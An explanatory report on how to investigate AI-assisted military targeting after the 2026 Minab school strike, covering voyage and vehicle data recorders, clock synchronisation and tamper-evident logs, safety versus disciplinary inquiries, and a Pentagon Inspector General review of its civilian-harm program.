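On March 12, 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped identify the school in Minab as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). A "yes" to the second question could mislead them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays the Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that staff had reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. Lawmakers would need to know what each reviewer had looked at. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's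 *Questions for Congress* (2026) was still proposing questions for defense officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

### Recorders in ships, cars and robots

International rules require a voyage data recorder on passenger ships and on larger cargo ships. It stores the ship's position and speed, the radar picture, orders to the engine and rudder, alarms, radio calls and conversation on the bridge. Recorders installed since July 2014 keep at least the last 48 hours in both a fixed capsule and one that floats free if the ship sinks, and at least 30 days in a further copy on board.

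Recorded conversations helped investigators after the American cargo ship El Faro sank in a hurricane in October 2015, killing all 33 people aboard. A search team recovered the ship's recorder the next year from about 4,600 meters down. On roughly 26 hours of audio, investigators heard officers worry about the route while the captain relied on weather information that was hours out of date. No one survived to describe those conversations, and a log of courses and engine orders would not have included them. A targeting cell could record its discussions in the same way, although people may speak less freely if they know a court could hear them.

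Cars record less. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a data storage system for automated driving that logs when the software starts or stops driving, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency maneuver or detects a collision. Each entry has a date, a reason where one applies and a time accurate to within a second. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version.

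Police can use these entries to establish whether the person or the software was driving, which will matter for users who claim immunity under Britain's new law. But the system does not have to store camera images or the software's classifications, so after a crash like the one in Tempe, its records could not show investigators that the software had kept reclassifying the pedestrian. One-second accuracy is also too coarse to show whether a driver had 0.2 seconds or 1.2 seconds to respond to an alarm.

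Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, two British researchers, proposed a more ambitious recorder in 2017. Their "ethical black box" would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did. They compared it to an aircraft's flight recorder and argued that robots also needed a proper process for investigating accidents. The box would be very useful after an accident with a single robot, but when sensing is distributed, the error may have begun in another organization's computer, and the box would hold only the wrong result the robot received.

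### Clocks, tampering and custody

To combine records from several organizations, investigators must put events in the right order. If a drone unit's clock is two seconds ahead of the command center's, a warning the unit sent one second before an officer's approval will appear in its log as one second after it. The officer will then seem to have given approval before the warning was sent.

Computers can measure the difference by exchanging messages. The command center sends a request at time *t*₁ on its own clock. The unit receives it at *t*₂ and replies at *t*₃ on the unit's clock, and the reply arrives at *t*₄ on the command center's clock. If both messages take equally long, the unit's clock is ahead by

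[(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)] / 2

Suppose the four times are 0, 2.04, 2.05 and 0.09 seconds. The estimated difference between the clocks is 2 seconds. The two messages took 0.08 seconds in total, so the estimate is off by at most 0.04 seconds, even if one message was much slower than the other. The computers must repeat the measurement, because a clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains 1.7 seconds a day.

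Organizations must also agree on a time standard. GPS time is 18 seconds ahead of coordinated universal time (UTC), the basis of civil time. If one log used GPS time and another used UTC, their timestamps for the same event would differ by almost the length of the officer's whole review.

A log is also weak evidence if the people under investigation could have altered it. To make changes detectable, software can add a fingerprint to each entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If someone later changes "14 months" to "4 months", that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the ones after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should send its latest fingerprint to an outside body every few minutes. An entry that was false when the system wrote it would still pass the check.

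The evidence on Minab shows that records may be spread across several organizations. According to Military Times, sources told CNN that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated information and that Central Command had used it to create the coordinates. Palantir ran the software, and the US Navy fired the missiles. The Decoder reports that the main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years behind schedule.

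After a strike like this, each organization should immediately give a sealed copy of its records to a custodian outside the chain of command, who logs everyone who handles it. Staff should correct a wrong database entry at once so that it cannot cause another strike, but they must keep the old version. All organizations should use the same permanent identifier for the target, because a reused number can combine the records of two different objects, as apparently happened on the Vincennes.

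### Do machines leave better evidence than people?

Filler argues that human judgment under stress has always been opaque, and that AI systems can record the information they considered and the options they rejected more objectively than people can remember. The tapes that corrected the Vincennes crew's memories and the detailed data from the car in Tempe support this.

Critics reply that a modern model's decisions are much harder to reconstruct than events recorded on a radar tape. A neural network can contain billions of numbers, and an investigator who repeats every calculation may still be unable to give a court a usable explanation. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question can produce a different ranking. The log must therefore contain the original output, and the armed force must keep the exact model, even if its maker has replaced it.

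Removing one input at a time can also mislead investigators. Suppose that one in ten buildings is a valid target, and that the software has an old database entry for a building and a copy of that entry under another name. It treats them as separate evidence, each 15 times as likely for a valid target as for any other building, and calculates a 96 percent chance that the building is a valid target. If an investigator removes the original entry, the software still calculates 63 percent because of the copy. If the software recommends anything above 50 percent, the investigator might conclude that the entry made no difference. The figure would return to 10 percent only if the investigator removed both, and the investigator would need records of where each came from to know that one was a copy of the other.

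Automatically generated explanations can also mislead investigators. Military Times reports that Maven uses the language model Claude to help rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. Even a well-written justification may not describe what produced the ranking, and investigators could mistake it for a lawyer's reasoning unless the log identifies who or what wrote it.

Human Rights Watch (2026) wants states to require explainability and traceability in all military AI systems before they lift a proposed moratorium. Filler, who opposes a ban on military AI, also believes commanders must understand their systems, and would sometimes choose a simpler system over a more advanced one. In practice, they disagree about whether knowing a model's error rate is enough, or whether someone must also be able to explain each output.

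An approval log raises a different difficulty, which witnesses discussed at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the hearing notice, lists five witnesses from universities and advocacy or research groups. According to Oliverio, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance addressed the approval button, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston discussed auditing systems and reconstructing decisions. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA asked how to judge whether a human had exercised discernment.

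A better log helps more with Chapa's subject than with Klasing's. It can show that an officer never opened a file, but it can't show whether an officer who had a file open for five minutes was thinking about it. Investigators should therefore interview the officer within days, before news reports change what the officer remembers, and compare the answers with the log.

### Safety inquiries and inquiries into fault

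An officer will speak more openly if the interview cannot lead to punishment. Civil aviation has long separated accident investigations from efforts to assign blame. Under the international rules, investigators work only to prevent future accidents, and authorities protect witness statements and cockpit recordings from most other uses.

The US Air Force applies a similar principle by investigating serious crashes twice. A safety board can promise witnesses that their statements will stay confidential and that commanders will not use them for discipline. A separate accident board then conducts its own interviews and writes a public report. Both boards use the wreckage and the flight data. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), which followed an airman's injury during an ejection, the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release confidential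 statements that witnesses had made to safety investigators.

Suppose that, in the clinic case, a designer had noticed months earlier that the screen hid old dates. The designer could tell a safety inquiry, and every unit could then correct its screens within days. But if prosecutors could read the statement, a lawyer would probably advise the designer to say nothing, and the next outdated entry might kill more people.

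Under this protection, if a colonel admitted to a safety inquiry that the danger was obvious, the prosecutor would never hear it. Armed forces can limit this loss of evidence by protecting only what people tell the safety inquiry. The log, the colonel's written order and earlier messages would remain available to everyone, and the prosecutor could question the colonel separately. Under Article 31 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, military investigators must warn a suspect of the right to remain silent before questioning. A single inquiry would have trouble both keeping statements confidential and collecting evidence for a trial.

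Victims' families may want to know who was at fault as well as how to prevent another strike, so they need both kinds of inquiry. Holland Michel warns that accountability hidden from the public is unlikely to be effective, a concern that applies to both the redacted Gettysburg findings and the unpublished Minab report. The United States has no permanent body outside the Pentagon that investigates strikes on civilians the way the NTSB investigates crashes.

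### The inspector general's review

Even a complete log cannot show whom a missile killed, so investigators need to compare it with reports from the ground. The Pentagon was building a database for these reports when the Army stopped funding it. In May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published a review of the wider program to reduce and respond to civilian harm.

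The program's 2022 plan contained 11 objectives and 133 actions, all due by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon fully met none of the objectives. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven and partly completed four, according to the main text, though an appendix gives the counts as six and five. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed abolishing or greatly reducing the program's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

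As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on these proposals. But the program's steering committee had stopped meeting, many specialists had left or moved to other jobs, and the center had lost its leaders. The program had already shrunk without an announced decision that anyone could ask Hegseth to justify.

The day after the report's official date, the top US commander for the Iran war said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that the unfinished database could have served that purpose. But according to the DoD Inspector General, user tests had found significant problems that made the database unusable even before the Army suspended work on it. More money might have fixed those problems.

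Two other findings affect the quality of future investigations. The Joint Staff had issued no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions to answer and sources to check. It also had not standardized how confident commanders must be before they treat a target as positively identified, so "high confidence" may mean different things in different commands' logs. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked it to standardize only the terminology in its doctrine.

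The DoD Inspector General concluded that, because of the cuts, the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. An analysis in Just Security goes further, saying that the Pentagon is violating the law. The Intercept (2026) reported that ten Democratic lawmakers wrote in July that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply. The Inspector General's more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the review established that people and tools were missing but did not examine individual strikes. The review also ended in September 2025, before the war with Iran.

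Critics disagree about how far to trust the review. A former head of harm assessments at the center called it a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security notes that the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general and that some people doubt his successor's independence. Officials also refused to let the evaluators observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress.

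The inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, rejected the main recommendation, a plan to ensure compliance with the law. He argued that the Pentagon already complied because it had named a senior official for civilian casualties and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the law also requires this official to oversee investigations, record-keeping and responses to harm. The center was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026) in July. Colby expected a separate review of the civilian-harm policy to be complete by December 31, 2026.
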